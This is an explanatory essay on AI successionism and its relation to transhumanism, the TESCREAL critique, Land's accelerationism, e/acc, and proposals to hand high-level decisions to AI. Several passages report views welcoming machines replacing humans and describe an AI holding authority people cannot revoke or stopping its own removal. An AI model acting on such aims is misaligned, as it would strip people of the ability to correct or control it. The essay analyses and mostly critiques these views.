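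In *Transhumanism*, a 1957 essay reprinted in 2015, the biologist Julian Huxley defined transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He thought that humans had been put in charge of evolution without being asked. Like Davis, he gave humanity a cosmic purpose, but he thought that purpose was to develop our own possibilities. His methods were better education, less ugly towns, population control and techniques of spiritual development, and he did not mention thinking machines. Even so, he thought that people would one day live as differently from us as we do from Peking man, an early human who lived in China hundreds of thousands of years ago. Such a large change is hard to reconcile with "man remaining man".

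*Julian Huxley and Transhumanism* traces the modern transhumanist movement to Max More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute. The Extropians, who organised in the late 1980s, valued "perpetual progress" and "self-transformation", as Torres recounts in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023). More later wrote, in a passage quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, that human nature has no claim on our allegiance and is "just one point along an evolutionary pathway". A successionist could agree with this, but More goes on to say that we can learn to reshape our own nature as we like, so he expects us to still exist afterwards.

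The roboticist Hans Moravec was less attached to humans being part of the future. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he predicts a "postbiological" world in which the human race is "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he also compares the machines of the time to newborns, which need constant care but will match our complexity within a century and then exceed anything we know. The novelist Brad Leithauser, in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book, wrote that Moravec was in effect redrawing the tree of life so that its deepest division lay between organic and inorganic life rather than between plants and animals.

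Moravec assures his readers that this future is "not oblivion", and he plainly welcomes it. His position is AI successionism, decades before anyone used the name. Yet the same book describes an operation in which a robot surgeon transfers a patient's mind to a computer, one layer of brain at a time. Moravec thus offers his readers a way to join humanity's successors, although he predicts that those successors could manage without them.

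Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later joined Google, made the merger of humans and machines central to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects people to combine with their technology so completely that nobody can tell the two apart, and he regards the resulting civilisation as still human. He also meant to live to see it, which need not matter to someone who only wants machines to inherit the Earth. According to The American Scholar, he was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of surviving until medicine could reverse ageing.

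Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper on digital minds, gave the most exact definition of a posthuman. His essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" defines it as a being with at least one capacity, for health, thought or emotion, that greatly exceeds anything a present-day human could reach without new technology. The definition doesn't require a posthuman to have once been human, so a sufficiently intelligent AI might qualify. The title, however, refers to what Bostrom wants for himself, and in the essay he asks readers to imagine their own 170th birthday, when they feel stronger than ever and have invented new forms of art.

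### What the heirs would inherit

These writers suggest a test. Transhumanists want us, or something continuous with us, to go on in a new form. Successionists would accept heirs that share no body, memory or descent with us. Four possible heirs show how well the test works:

| Heir | Body | Memory | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gradually enhanced human | Changes part by part | Kept | Kept |
| A copied mind | Replaced by a computer | Kept | A copy, not a child |
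| An AI trained on human writing | Nothing in common | Traces of millions of people | Only through its training |
| Moravec's robot children | Nothing in common | Whatever we teach them | Only through our having built them |

Gradual enhancement is the clearest case of continuity, since people generally regard someone who gets a pacemaker as the same person afterward. Such enhancement has already begun in a modest way. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles reported in 1999 that about a tenth of Americans were technically cyborgs because they had pacemakers, artificial joints or similar devices.

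But small changes add up. If each generation replaced a twentieth of what it had inherited, less than 1 percent of the original would remain after ninety generations, even though all parents would have recognised their own children. Humans descended from fish through similarly gradual changes. A transhumanist can call this continuity, but it would mean little to the original ancestors.

Torres (2025) argues in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that an uploaded mind would not be you. Anyone who could copy a mind once could copy it twice, and then one copy might be in France while the other was in China. Since you cannot be in two places at once, Torres concludes that a self cannot be duplicated. But the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from similar cases that what matters is whether someone carries on your memories and character, even if that person is not strictly you.

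If Torres is right, a society whose members all uploaded themselves would have died out and left behind machines with its memories. It would have brought about AI succession by accident, even if none of its members were successionists. This may not be entirely hypothetical. Spinney (2026) reports in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests, all of whom worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their consciousness instead. He apparently expected the guests to survive but to be the last generation of the human family.

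An AI trained on human writing keeps much less of a person. A model trained on all of a woman's letters might imitate her style, but it would not remember her wedding, and she would not expect to live on in it. Such an AI might preserve a culture, much as Roman law outlived the Roman Empire. The researcher in New York who took comfort in the survival of the human spirit seems to have had something like this in mind. For someone who thinks culture is the most important thing about us, such an AI is humanity in a new form, and the difference between transhumanism and successionism disappears.

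Much depends on whether Moravec's robots can be called "children". Adoption shows that parents do not need to share genes with a child for it to be theirs. But an adopted child is already like its parents in nearly every way that matters, and people disagree about whether robots would be.

The reasons transhumanists give for their view can also support successionism. The philosopher Toby Ord expects that reaching our full potential would involve "us being transformed" into something beyond today's humanity, which sounds like continuity. But The American Scholar also quotes him as saying that he loves humanity for "our capacity to flourish" and not for being *Homo sapiens*. If that capacity were all that mattered, an AI that could flourish more than we can would have the better claim to the future, whether or not it had ever been human. This is close to Shiller's argument for replacement.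 A transhumanist who rejects his conclusion has to hold that continuity with us matters for its own sake.

### Torres's two steps

Torres thinks drawing this distinction too sharply hides a greater danger. In the October 2026 essay against the term "AI successionism", Torres classifies the view as one form of *pro-extinctionism*, the view that our biological species should give way to posthuman beings, whether machines or transformed humans. Many pro-extinctionists reject AI successionism because they want to become posthuman themselves. Readers who hear only about successionists may therefore assume that everyone else in Silicon Valley wants our species to continue.

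The agenda, as Torres describes it, has two steps:

1. Create a new posthuman species, or become one.
2. Let that species replace humanity.

People who hold the coexistence view want only the first step, but Torres argues that it would lead to the second regardless of their intentions. A later essay, Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, applies this argument to alignment. AI companies warn that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, but Torres thinks that one aligned with the dominant Silicon Valley worldview would almost certainly end our species too. Torres draws partly on experience as an active member of this movement from 2009 to 2019.

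The people Torres names describe their hopes differently. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has argued that we can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he signed up with a company that plans to preserve brains for uploading. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but adds that they carry risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out.

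When a New York Times columnist asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for so long that the columnist remarked on it, then said yes. He added that he wants people to transform their whole bodies, but that he would rather keep his own body than become a computer program.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is harder to classify. He and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence would kill us all, but Torres, in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, collects remarks in which he seems willing to see humans replaced by something better. Yudkowsky has said that being replaced by a better organism does not worry him, and that his concern is that "the organism won't be better." He told Faggella that if sacrificing humanity were the only reliable way to get superintelligences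 that cared about one another and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off."

Yudkowsky sides with the successionists on one hypothetical choice. He would prefer a universe of happy superintelligences without humans to one that has humans but no such superintelligences. But he also said that we do not face that choice, and he saw a case for letting existing people refuse any upgrade to their brains.

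Truthdig also quotes Yudkowsky musing that people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave the planet as a park. Torres takes this as a callous proposal to eliminate humanity. In context, Yudkowsky was wondering whether people would feel sentimental enough about the Earth to preserve it. He did not say where the humans would go, and the remark is too vague to show that he wants them dead.

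Part of the disagreement is about words. Philosophers distinguish *terminal extinction*, in which our species dies out, from *final extinction*, in which it dies out and leaves no posthuman descendants. Torres believes that Yudkowsky and Soares care only about preventing final extinction, and that the "humanity" they say they want to save includes whatever we might turn into. In the Truthdig article *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres acknowledges that many people in these circles would "vehemently reject" the pro-extinctionist label and say they care deeply about avoiding human extinction. If Torres is right about how they use the words, they could be sincere and still be content for *Homo sapiens* to disappear.

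### Would posthumans keep us?

Torres's case therefore depends on the claim that useless and costly humans would not last long beside posthumans.

We might well be useless to posthumans, but people often look after those who have no economic use. Most societies support citizens who are too old to work, partly because someone loves them and partly because they have rights and votes. Posthumans who had once been human would start out with human parents and friends. The argument is therefore weakest against the transhumanists Torres wants to add to the list of pro-extinctionists, and strongest against successionists, whose successors might have no ties to us. But even transformed humans' ties to us would weaken over time, and few people do much for relatives as distant as fourth cousins.

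Posthumans would also have to give up very little to keep us. In the future Torres describes, they surround the Sun with collectors, known as a Dyson swarm, and harvest nearly all of its energy. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so posthumans who cared about us even slightly could easily leave us our share. But if they did not care at all, the small size of that share would make no difference. Torres compares us to ants in the path of a new road, whose builders do not consider how easily they could go around the anthill.

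The outcome therefore depends on whether the posthumans would care about us and continue to. Torres doubts that anyone could guarantee this, at least if a superintelligence were in charge. Truthdig quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says that promising permanent safety from a system that keeps rewriting itself is like promising a perpetual motion machine.

Simple arithmetic supports the worry. If whatever protected humans had a 1 percent chance of collapsing each century, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a hundred thousand. But any constant risk compounds this way, and a world without posthumans would still have wars and plagues. The calculation makes it unlikely that coexistence would last forever, but it does not support Torres's stronger suggestion that we would survive for only "a brief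 moment".

Our species could also end without anyone being harmed. Latin lost its native speakers without anyone killing them, as their descendants' speech slowly became Italian, French and Spanish. *Homo sapiens* might disappear in the same way if every human eventually chose enhancement. That would be extinction in the biological sense, but most people would mind it far less than a massacre by machines. A term that covers both outcomes obscures at least as much as "AI successionism" does.

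Even if Torres is right that coexistence would fail, people who want humans to survive do not favour extinction merely because they misjudge the odds. Torres could fairly reply that humanity would be in just as much danger as if they did. The two-step analysis is therefore useful as a serious warning about where some plans could lead, but it does not reliably show what the planners want.

### The TESCREAL thesis

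Pro-extinctionism is part of a larger theory. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres coined the acronym *TESCREAL* for seven overlapping ideologies that they hold responsible for the race to build superintelligence:

- transhumanism
- Extropianism, the early organised form of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which expects technological change to outrun human understanding, perhaps because AI improves itself
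- cosmism, which wants humans to merge with technology and spread through the universe
- Rationalism, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and tries to improve people's reasoning
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which holds that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises their paper. Drawing on the movements' own writings, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics, they conclude that the seven movements share roots in twentieth-century eugenics, overlapping memberships, discriminatory attitudes and an expectation of either paradise or doom. They also argue that rich supporters have given the bundle enormous influence. Huxley is an important link to eugenics because he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Truthdig compares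 the ideologies to suburbs that have spread until no one can find the borders between them.

One objection to the TESCREAL bundle is that it includes people who oppose one another. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, thinks delaying it would lead to deaths. James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh have called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles.

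Gebru and Torres reply that these are disagreements between people who share the same basic vision. Both sides think advanced technology could take us to a paradise among the stars, and they disagree about how likely we are to die before we get there. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's verdict that effective altruists and effective accelerationists (who want AI as fast as possible) have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". This reply works well for Yudkowsky and Andreessen, but poorly for an effective altruist who buys malaria nets and has no opinion about humanity's future in space.

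Ozy Brennan makes a more general version of this criticism in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*. Brennan grants that the concept draws attention to premises that people in Silicon Valley rarely state, such as that human minds are not special and that minds descended from ours should spread through space. But Brennan argues that Torres mistakes the premises of a conversation for the beliefs of everyone in it, and writes as though anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies accepts the rest. Brennan says that plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

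Gebru and Torres accept some of this. They write that the ideologies drive the race to build human-level AI "even though not everyone associated with the goal" shares them, and a Truthdig article says that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views. This is reasonable, since a movement can steer an industry without converting everyone in it. But the Truthdig article first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of them, which is a much looser standard. Readers who have the strict definition in mind when the word is used loosely will attribute beliefs to people who have never held them.

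Arguments from shared intellectual ancestry have a similar problem. Francis Galton, Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher did much to create modern statistics, and all three were eugenicists, but using their methods today does not suggest that someone supports eugenics. Gebru and Torres also cite what leading figures have said about race and IQ. Those statements count against the people who made them and anyone who agrees with them, but they do not show what other members of the same communities believe.

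Brennan compares the label "TESCREAL" to "liberal democracy." A medieval peasant who met some Republicans and Democrats would be struck by how much they agree on, such as choosing leaders by voting, and "liberal democracy" would be a useful name for it. But the peasant could not use the name to predict how any of them would vote. Similarly, an outsider can use "TESCREAL" to learn what people in Silicon Valley are likely to argue about, but would have to ask a particular person whether they want humans to give way to machines.

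## How the view relates to accelerationism

Effective accelerationists took their name from *accelerationism*, an older and much darker family of views that call for speeding up capitalism and technology to transform society. Accelerationists disagree about what the transformation is for, and only some of them want machines to take over.

### Land's runaway machine

Accelerationism began on the French left. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked what a revolutionary should do about capitalism. A poor country could withdraw from the world market, but they wondered whether it would be more revolutionary to push the market further and "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. In 1848, Marx had similarly said he favoured free trade because its destructiveness would bring the revolution sooner.

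The English philosopher Nick Land, who helped lead the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, kept the idea of acceleration but dropped the goal of revolution. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he explains the idea through two kinds of feedback. A thermostat corrects changes in temperature to keep a room as it is. Land argues that capitalism instead amplifies change, because trade pays for industry, industry makes more goods to trade, and each round makes the next one bigger. Land thinks this process has no purpose beyond its own growth, and he calls mankind "its temporary host, not its master."

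In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê, who is interviewing Land, explains how something people built for their own ends could stop serving them. Companies have to put most of their profits into better means of production, he argues, because a company that spent them on its owners' comfort would lose to its rivals. People wanted the machines as a way to get other things, but competition makes improving the machines the goal. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) presents Land as believing that capitalism is already an artificial intelligence, which runs on human brains for now. Land concluded in 1994 that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future," a line d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

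So far, people have done well out of capitalism. Households consume more than half of the world's economic output, and only about a quarter goes into investment. Land complains to Lê that societies treat capitalism as a goose that lays golden eggs and spend the eggs on other projects. But he could argue that the economy serves people only because it still depends on them as workers and customers, and that advanced AI could replace them in both roles, which could worry even people who reject his philosophy.

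Land's claim that the process is unstoppable is weaker. He told Lê that the Chinese were "stupendously good at stopping capitalism happening" until foreign powers humiliated them, and he fears that a dominant China would contain it again. If one society held capitalism back for centuries, others might restrain AI. Lê answers that politics can slow the process but never escape it. Land agrees and compares the puzzle to Calvinism, in which God has settled everything and people must still choose, but he admits that Calvinists never solved it. Lê's answer also sets no limit on how long politics could delay the process, and an unlimited delay is hard to distinguish from an escape.

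Land expects machines to replace us, but it is less clear whether he thinks this is good. When Palladium's essayist told him that the system must go on serving human purposes, Land called him a "monkey socialist". The essayist reports that Land's answer to whether the replacement should happen is "to shrug or even cheer it on". Land is a successionist only when he cheers it on, and by October 2025 he was mostly fatalistic. "The acceleration isn't progress," he said in Sobchak's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, adding that optimism and pessimism do not apply and that all we can do is cooperate with the process.

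Left-accelerationists such as Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, who published a manifesto in 2013, want to use the technology capitalism has produced to get beyond capitalism. Right-accelerationists agree with Land that capitalism and technology are inseparable. Unconditional accelerationists take neither side because they doubt that politics can steer the process at all. White supremacists who hope to cause social collapse through violence also use the word. Lê notes in the essay *The No-Human Future* (June 2026) that the head of Australia's security agency listed "accelerationists" among the country's terrorist threats in 2024. These violent accelerationists have nothing to do with AI succession, and neither do left-accelerationists who want machines to free people from work.

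### The physics of e/acc

*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, the movement for developing AI as fast as possible, began on Twitter. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, and several readers asked what it was. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

Verdon described how the movement began in a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said he had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent", and that he and his friends bonded in Twitter's audio chatrooms by mocking effective altruists and AI safety. From the start, therefore, e/acc has combined a theory of the cosmos with a complaint about regulation, and people can join for either. One sympathiser, in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*,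 joined because it covered everything the Extropians used to discuss on their mailing lists, from mind uploading to space travel.

Verdon and a co-author known as bayeslord gave the theory in July 2022, in a text listed as Jezos and bayeslord (2022), *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It starts from a result that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s. Hot coffee cools in a cold room, but nobody has seen a cold room heat a cup of coffee. Crooks's relation puts a number on this difference:

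P(forward, +σ) / P(reverse, −σ) = e^σ

Here σ is an amount of entropy in units of Boltzmann's constant. Entropy measures how widely energy has spread out. The relation compares the chance that a process produces that much entropy with the chance that the reversed process removes it. If σ is 3, producing it is about 20 times as likely as removing it. If σ is 10, it is about 22,000 times as likely. For a cup of coffee, σ is so large that the reverse never happens.

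The physicist Jeremy England applied this reasoning to matter that receives energy from outside, as the Earth's surface does from the Sun. Molecules there keep shifting between arrangements. If they reach a new arrangement by absorbing a lot of energy and then shedding it as heat, they are unlikely to return to the old one, because the dispersed heat would have to become concentrated again. Over time, matter can get stuck in arrangements that are good at absorbing energy from that source. England calls this *dissipative adaptation* and thinks it may help explain how life began.

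Verdon and bayeslord go much further. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into more entropy. They treat evolution as a special case of this tendency, since living things that copy themselves use up more energy, and intelligence as a faster version, because it helps living things find resources. In their account, companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs those resources to wherever they will help civilisation grow. They conclude that effective accelerationists should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up this process.

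Crooks's relation doesn't support the claim about futures. It compares a process with its own reverse, and a comparison of two different futures needs another term. Suppose A and B could both develop from the same starting point, and every route to each one produces a fixed amount of entropy, σ(A) or σ(B). Then:

P(A) / P(B) = e^(σ(A) − σ(B)) × R(A) / R(B)

R(A) is the chance that the reversed process would lead from A back to the start, and R(B) is the same for B. If A produces 10 units of entropy and B produces 5, the first term alone would make A about 148 times as likely as B. But if returning from A is a thousand times less likely than returning from B, B is nearly seven times as likely as A, even though it produces half the entropy.

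England's own equations include this extra term, so they describe a tendency that appears under some conditions. Matter can also settle into arrangements that absorb less energy. A loose bolt in a rattling car, for example, moves around until it drops into a corner where the shaking no longer disturbs it. Nothing in the physics shows that civilisations must use more and more energy, let alone that AI must replace humans.

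### From likely to good

Even if the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it wouldn't follow that we should help. A commenter on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The doctor might be right about the soil, but that wouldn't justify leaving her untreated.

Contributors to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, have raised this objection with effective accelerationists. One reports that they reply that it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. This reply addresses what is possible rather than what is good, and it is also false, because no choice available to us breaks the laws of thermodynamics. A country would produce entropy whether it banned advanced AI or built it, so those laws give no reason to prefer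 either.

Verdon and bayeslord also change what they are measuring. They begin the *Notes* by claiming that the universe favours turning energy into entropy, but end by claiming that it favours civilisations that turn energy into "utility". These aims are very different. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has more than a billion billion times the Sun's entropy, so collapsing stars would serve the first aim better than founding companies. Verdon and bayeslord want intelligence and life to spread through the universe, which is a much more attractive goal, but it is a value they add to the physics.

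Verdon and bayeslord have a stronger case if the physics is only background and their real claim is that free competition makes civilisation more capable. They point out that regulators work with simple models of a complicated world, that information gets worse as it passes up a hierarchy, and that a system with one person at the top has no protection against that person's mistakes. Many economists would agree with much of this. They also cite Ronald Fisher's theorem, that average fitness in a population rises faster when fitness varies more, to show why variety matters.

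Fitness in Fisher's theorem means success in leaving descendants, no matter whose they are. If a world had one AI for every million humans, and each year the human population grew by 1 percent while the number of AIs doubled, the AIs would outnumber humans in a little over twenty years. After thirty years, there would be about 800 AIs for every human. Average fitness would have risen sharply, but no human would be better off. Competition improves whatever it selects for, and it has benefited people partly because they were the customers.

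Verdon and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about "zombie" superintelligences, meaning ones with no consciousness, because conscious minds would outcompete them. This claim matters because many successionists fear an unconscious successor most. In support of it, the *Notes* only suggest that consciousness appears when intelligence becomes complex enough. Yet chess programs, which hardly anyone believes are conscious, beat every human player.

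### Which parts of e/acc are successionist

Critics most often quote the statement in the *Notes* that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Taken alone, this isn't successionist, because someone can lack allegiance to biological life without wanting AI to replace it.

The surrounding sentences show that Verdon leans towards AI successionism. He and others in the movement consider themselves "post-humanists", and they think that consciousness must move to non-biological materials to reach the stars. That might mean uploading humans, but he and bayeslord also write that regarding transhumanism as the only moral path is "awfully anthropocentric". They expect people to look back on that view as we look back on the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and they argue that we would not exist if every species had feared being overtaken by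 its own offshoots. They are telling readers to welcome minds that are not human and may never have been. This is AI successionism, or so close to it that the difference would matter only if the new minds chose to leave humans in charge.

Most of the movement's other claims have nothing to do with succession. Someone can think that markets find better uses for a new technology than officials do, that societies should experiment, or that energy should be abundant, and want all of it for the sake of people. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, is an example. He called himself a moderate Democrat in a tweet quoted in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), and wrote that the movement cares about "creating as much human abundance as possible". The blogger, an accelerationist of the older kind, was amused to see someone admit that e/acc was a centrist form of accelerationism.

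Palladium's essayist found the same division when he questioned accelerationists about AI. Some were optimists who said that technology has always been good for people and that AI will be the best technology of all. Others, whom he calls "honest extinctionists", thought that technology had served humans because only humans were intelligent enough to use it, that AI would end this monopoly, and that we should go ahead anyway. He found the optimists incurious about whether they were right. These are one writer's impressions of the people he happened to meet, but the extinctionists had identified the weak point in the optimists' case. Earlier tools such as the plough still needed people to use them, so their benefits are little evidence of what will happen with a machine that can run the farm itself.

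### The Techno-Optimist Manifesto

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is also hard to classify, because he borrows from both Land and Verdon but still puts humans first. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, he lists both men among the "patron saints" of his outlook, naming Verdon by his pseudonym. He takes from Land the idea of a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upwards forever, and he calls for accelerating it.

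Yet Andreessen insists that the machine works for us, and that people are and always will be the masters of technology. He wants the human population to grow to 50 billion or more and to settle other planets, which is hard to reconcile with hoping that machines will replace us. Judged by what he wants, he is not a successionist. He takes the idea of the machine from Land but rejects Land's view of where it is going.

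The manifesto never justifies this. Land argued that competition turns the host's tools into the host's masters, and Andreessen answers with only an assertion. He also lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names of a long campaign against technology, although people who work on these subjects are trying to keep humans in charge. He could reply that AI is a tool like any other. His firm's summary of a podcast, Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, presents AI as "best understood as code" and compares the fear of it to the fear of nuclear power. But nuclear reactors do not make plans, and if AI systems come to make better plans than their owners, people who wanted only human abundance may help bring about a succession they never intended.

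### Verdon since 2022 and e/acc in 2026

Verdon's later remarks are softer than the *Notes*, but they leave much unclear. A defender writing in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls it a smear to say that Verdon would accept an AI that killed everyone. The defender says Verdon does not think this would happen, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less than one with more.

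This is somewhat reassuring as a statement of his values, but as a prediction it reverses the mistake in the *Notes* by treating an outcome as unlikely because it would be terrible. It also protects consciousness in general, not humans in particular, since replacing us with enough conscious AIs would increase the total amount of consciousness.

He has also described the movement's aim as climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use, so a civilisation of machines could rank as highly as one of people. In notes on his interview with Verdon, the investor Joe Lonsdale describes e/acc as a response to people who sow distrust of technology and an attempt to inspire a cultural and technological renaissance in the West. Verdon thus rejects a massacre and speaks warmly of human civilisation, but neither commits him to keeping biological humans in the lead. Samuel's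 2026 account of successionism in Vox still includes him.

The name has spread well beyond his philosophy. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, some observers explained it as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists, according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. After the 2024 American election, technology executives invoked e/acc in calling for lighter regulation. In his 2026 essay, Lê says today's techno-optimist accelerationists dream that new technologies will lift humanity close to paradise, and he thinks they have misunderstood accelerationism.

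The older philosophical movement has faded. In a 2025 essay for the art journal e-flux, Benjamin Noys, the critic who made "accelerationism" a common term, describes "a brief age of manifestos" and calls the movement a corpse that still matters for arguments about AI. By 2026, then, "e/acc" usually means support for faster technology and fewer rules, and the label is little evidence of whether someone wants humans to survive.

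### What the two movements share

Successionists and accelerationists both tend to distrust restraint. Land and Lê agree that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous, if not exactly the same thing", because both try to make a powerful process serve human purposes. Verdon objects to regulators for a similar reason. Successionists who think it wrong to hold AI back, or even to give it human values, make the same objection for the sake of the machines.

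They also tend to trust the process, which for Land is capital and for Verdon is thermodynamics and markets. Sutton trusts that intelligence will keep advancing and thinks we should embrace it. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* criticises e/acc for presenting a technological demand as inevitable and putting it above human dignity. The criticism is fair to the *Notes* and to anyone who answers a moral objection by saying that resistance is useless, but it is less fair to Tan, who favours speed on the grounds that people would be better off.

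A person can support accelerationism without successionism, or successionism without accelerationism. Tan wants AI to develop quickly but does not want it to become humanity's successor, while Shiller and Faggella could accept a long wait for the right successor.

Suppose researchers showed that the fastest route to superintelligence would leave humans alive but powerless, and that a route ten years slower would keep them in charge. Given their stated aims, Tan and Andreessen ought to take the slower route, but a successionist who would welcome any heir more intelligent than humans would take the faster one.

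## Handing decisions to AI while humanity survives

Some people want humanity to survive but do not think that humans need to stay in charge. They favour a *handover*, in which humanity survives but deliberately transfers high-level decisions to AI. After a complete handover, people might live long and comfortable lives, but they would no longer direct the future.

Scott Alexander separates this view from successionism in his essay "Against Against Handover" (October 2026). According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an investor's newsletter, Alexander defines successionists as people who think AI should rule the Earth even if it tramples on human interests. "Handoverists" put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds this plausible and says that almost everyone in AI safety opposes succession. Panickssery had a very different impression,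 and neither offers a count.

The difference is like the one between a guardian and an heir. A guardian may take over an old woman's decisions when she can no longer manage her affairs, but he has to make them for her benefit. An heir to her house can do what he likes with it.

### How much people might hand over

People can give AI much more or much less authority than the word "handover" suggests. Medicine shows the range:

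| What people hand over | Example | Who prevails in a disagreement | Can people take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A task | AI reads a scan, and a doctor chooses the treatment | The doctor | Yes, at once |
| A field | AI runs the hospitals, and ministers set its goals and budget | The ministers | Yes, with some disruption |
| Final authority | AI sets the goals and budget too | The AI | Yes, if parliament changes the law |
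| Irrevocable authority | AI does all this, and nobody can change the law | The AI | No |

Humans already give one another everything in the table except irrevocable authority. For example, a government cannot overrule an independent central bank on interest rates, but parliament can change the law that made the bank independent. Human power has never been permanent, because people amend constitutions and every dictator eventually dies. An AI need not die, and a superintelligence might be able to stop anyone from removing it.

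Even when the law allows a transfer to be reversed, it can become permanent because people lose the skills to take over again. If careers in medicine last forty years and hospitals stop training doctors, a quarter of the profession will disappear every decade. After forty years, parliament could still vote to put doctors back in charge, but there would be none left. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes a similar warning from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who predicts that within twenty years humans may no longer understand finance, politics or science, and will have "no idea what is happening anymore". That would make it hard for them to overrule the systems running those fields.

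Competition could push people to hand decisions to AI even if nobody wanted to. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" observes that a handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that organisations have prospered by bringing the machine future about faster and "giving more of oneself to it" (post reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Being Against Handoverism*). If companies that let AI make their decisions grow faster than those that don't, most of the economy could end up under AI control without anyone choosing a handover.

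### The conditions supporters set

The case for handover starts from tasks that machines do better than people. According to *Scoop*, Mills's (2026) report for Axios, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others think that refusing to give AI control becomes irrational or even unethical once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars. If the cars prove statistically safer than human drivers, people should do much less of the driving.

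This is a good argument for letting AI drive, because nearly everyone wants fewer deaths on the road, anyone can count them, and the passenger still chooses the destination. But much of politics is disagreement about goals, such as how to weigh liberty against safety or the interests of the old against those of the young, and no accident statistics could show that an AI weighs these better.

Alexander describes five versions of handover, which Parekh lists as "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The names suggest very different amounts of power. In political theory, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence and fraud, so an AI modelled on it would have final authority over very little. Presidents usually hold office under a constitution that allows their removal. A parliament divides power among its members, which gives some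 protection if one of them turns out badly. Kemalism was the programme of Kemal Atatürk, who modernised Turkey from above. The Turkish army later made itself the programme's guardian, and several times removed an elected government before returning power to civilians. An AI in that role would presumably leave ordinary politics to humans but step in when it thought they had gone badly wrong.

Teslo thinks Alexander prefers the "God" version. If people have built a godlike AI and "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned, Alexander sees no reason not to tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

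A supporter could add that people might lose less self-government than they expect. A fully aligned AI would know that people like to make their own decisions, and it could leave most decisions to them. But people would keep that control only for as long as the AI allowed it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could not stop him.

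Alexander's conditions concern the AI, while *AI 2040* mostly sets conditions for the world around it. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts include the scenario in which an AI kills almost everyone, published *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the plan, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

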